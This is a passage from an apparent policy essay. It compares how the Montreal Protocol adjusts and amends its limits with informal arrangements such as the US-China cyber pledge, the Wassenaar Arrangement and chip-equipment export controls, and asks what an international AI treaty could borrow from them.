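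### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol tightened its limits twice, although governments often cite the difficulty of updating treaties as a reason to stay informal. The treaty originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. That limit was soon too weak, so in 1990 the parties decided to eliminate these gases by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

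They could do this quickly because Article 2 distinguishes adjustments from amendments. An adjustment changes the limit or deadline for a chemical the treaty already controls. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment then binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN formally notifies them, and no legislature has to ratify it.

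In practice the parties have always adjusted the limits by consensus. The possibility of a vote probably still matters, because a government that expects to lose one has a reason to bargain instead of refusing. The Wassenaar Arrangement has no way to outvote a member, so Russia can refuse indefinitely.

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs, which had replaced ozone-depleting gases but warm the climate. The amendment took effect for the first countries in 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

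Negotiators could copy this division in an AI treaty. Lowering an existing limit on training operations would be an adjustment. Limiting something the treaty did not mention, such as the computing power a finished model uses when it runs, would need an amendment. Since AI developers change their methods more often than chemical companies do, the drafters would have to define the controlled activities broadly, or the treaty would soon need amendments that states would have to ratify.

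The voting rule would be harder to copy, because the United States and China would each probably insist on a veto. A government might accept the risk of losing a vote on refrigerants but not on a technology that it expects to decide the balance of power. The Montreal Protocol also benefited from the substitutes that chemical companies were developing, a fund that paid for developing countries to switch, and its own restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out.

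Scientists could also check the results by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories, and emissions soon fell. A forbidden AI training run leaves no such trace, and the checks on chips that might take the place of air measurements are still under development.

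### Few participants, national laws and visible conduct

The table compares the informal deals on the conditions that seem to have helped them most. Phase One is there for contrast.

| Deal | Participants | Did national law carry it out? | Could others see the conduct? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber pledge | 2 | Not against a state's own hackers | Poorly | Hacking fell for a time, then accusations of breach |
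| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 | Yes | Partly, through reports and trade data | Still working, but slow to add new technology |
| Chipmaking equipment | 3 | Yes | Yes, machines are large and few companies make them | Lasted, with stricter rules over time |
| Phase One (signed and binding) | 2 | No law required companies to buy | Yes | Missed by a wide margin |

Deals with fewer participants are easier to reach and update, but the cyber pledge and Phase One had only two each and still went badly. Backing from national law seems to matter more. Dutch customs officers apply the chip equipment rules whatever diplomats are doing, and a company that ignores them faces prosecution. In the 2015 cyber pledge, Xi promised to restrain his own intelligence services, but no Chinese court would have enforced that promise.

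Being able to see what a party was doing helped most when somebody was ready to act on it. American officials could see which machines ASML was selling and pressed the Dutch government to restrict more of them. They could see the Phase One shortfall just as clearly but did not penalise it.

The successful deals (export-control groups and the chip equipment understanding) mostly restrict what outsiders can buy. Members lose some sales but keep the technology for themselves. Allies could make the same kind of deal to keep model weights or dangerous hacking tools away from other countries, and they could probably carry out much of it under existing export laws. A US-Chinese agreement to slow AI development would instead require each government to restrain its own developers for the benefit of a rival, as the cyber pledge required China to restrain its own hackers. Neither country has a law written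 to enforce such a promise to the other.
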